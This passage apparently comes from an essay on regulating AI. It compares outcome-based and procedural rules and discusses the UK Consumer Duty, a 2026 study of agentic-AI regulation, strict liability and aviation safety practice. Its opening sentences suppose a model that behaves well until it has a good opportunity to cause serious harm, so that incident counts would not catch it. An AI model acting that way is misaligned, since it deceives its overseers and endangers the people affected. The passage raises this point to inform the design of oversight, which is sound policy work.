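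Counts of lesser events would miss a model that behaves well until it has a good opportunity to cause serious harm, because it would produce no lesser events beforehand. Its developer would have an excellent record until then.

### When outcome rules become procedures again

Some people expect any rule about results to turn back into a rule about procedure. A company that will be punished for a bad result wants to know in advance what would count as enough care, so the regulator publishes guidance describing steps, and companies document that they took them. In Britain, the Consumer Duty has required financial firms since 2023 to act to deliver good outcomes for customers. The regulator explained it in a long guidance document, and each firm's board has to approve a yearly report on how the firm is doing.

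Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, compared British rules for online platforms and financial services, data protection law and the EU AI Act. They found that companies comply with each mainly through their own governance, by identifying risks, putting safeguards in place, monitoring them for failures and making improvements. They also expect oversight after the event to become less effective as AI systems act more independently, because people will be less able to foresee what the systems do.

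Reed and colleagues point out that legal responsibility for an agent or a machine usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable and what precautions the defendant took, which are questions about process. Insurers also ask about procedures when they have too few past claims to judge the risk.

Strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm no matter how careful it was, is less prone to the drift. A court wouldn't need to decide whether the company had followed good practice, so the company wouldn't need records to prove that it had. It would still write procedures for its own benefit, but it could drop any that didn't help.

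Procedures do tend to become empty rituals, as the objection says, but a procedure that comes from a known failure is better than one written in advance and never tested. Aviation's rules include many steps that investigators added after crashes. Such a step becomes a ritual if nobody checks it against later events. A regulator could reduce that risk by giving its guidance an expiry date and renewing a step only if incident data or tests showed that it still prevented failures.
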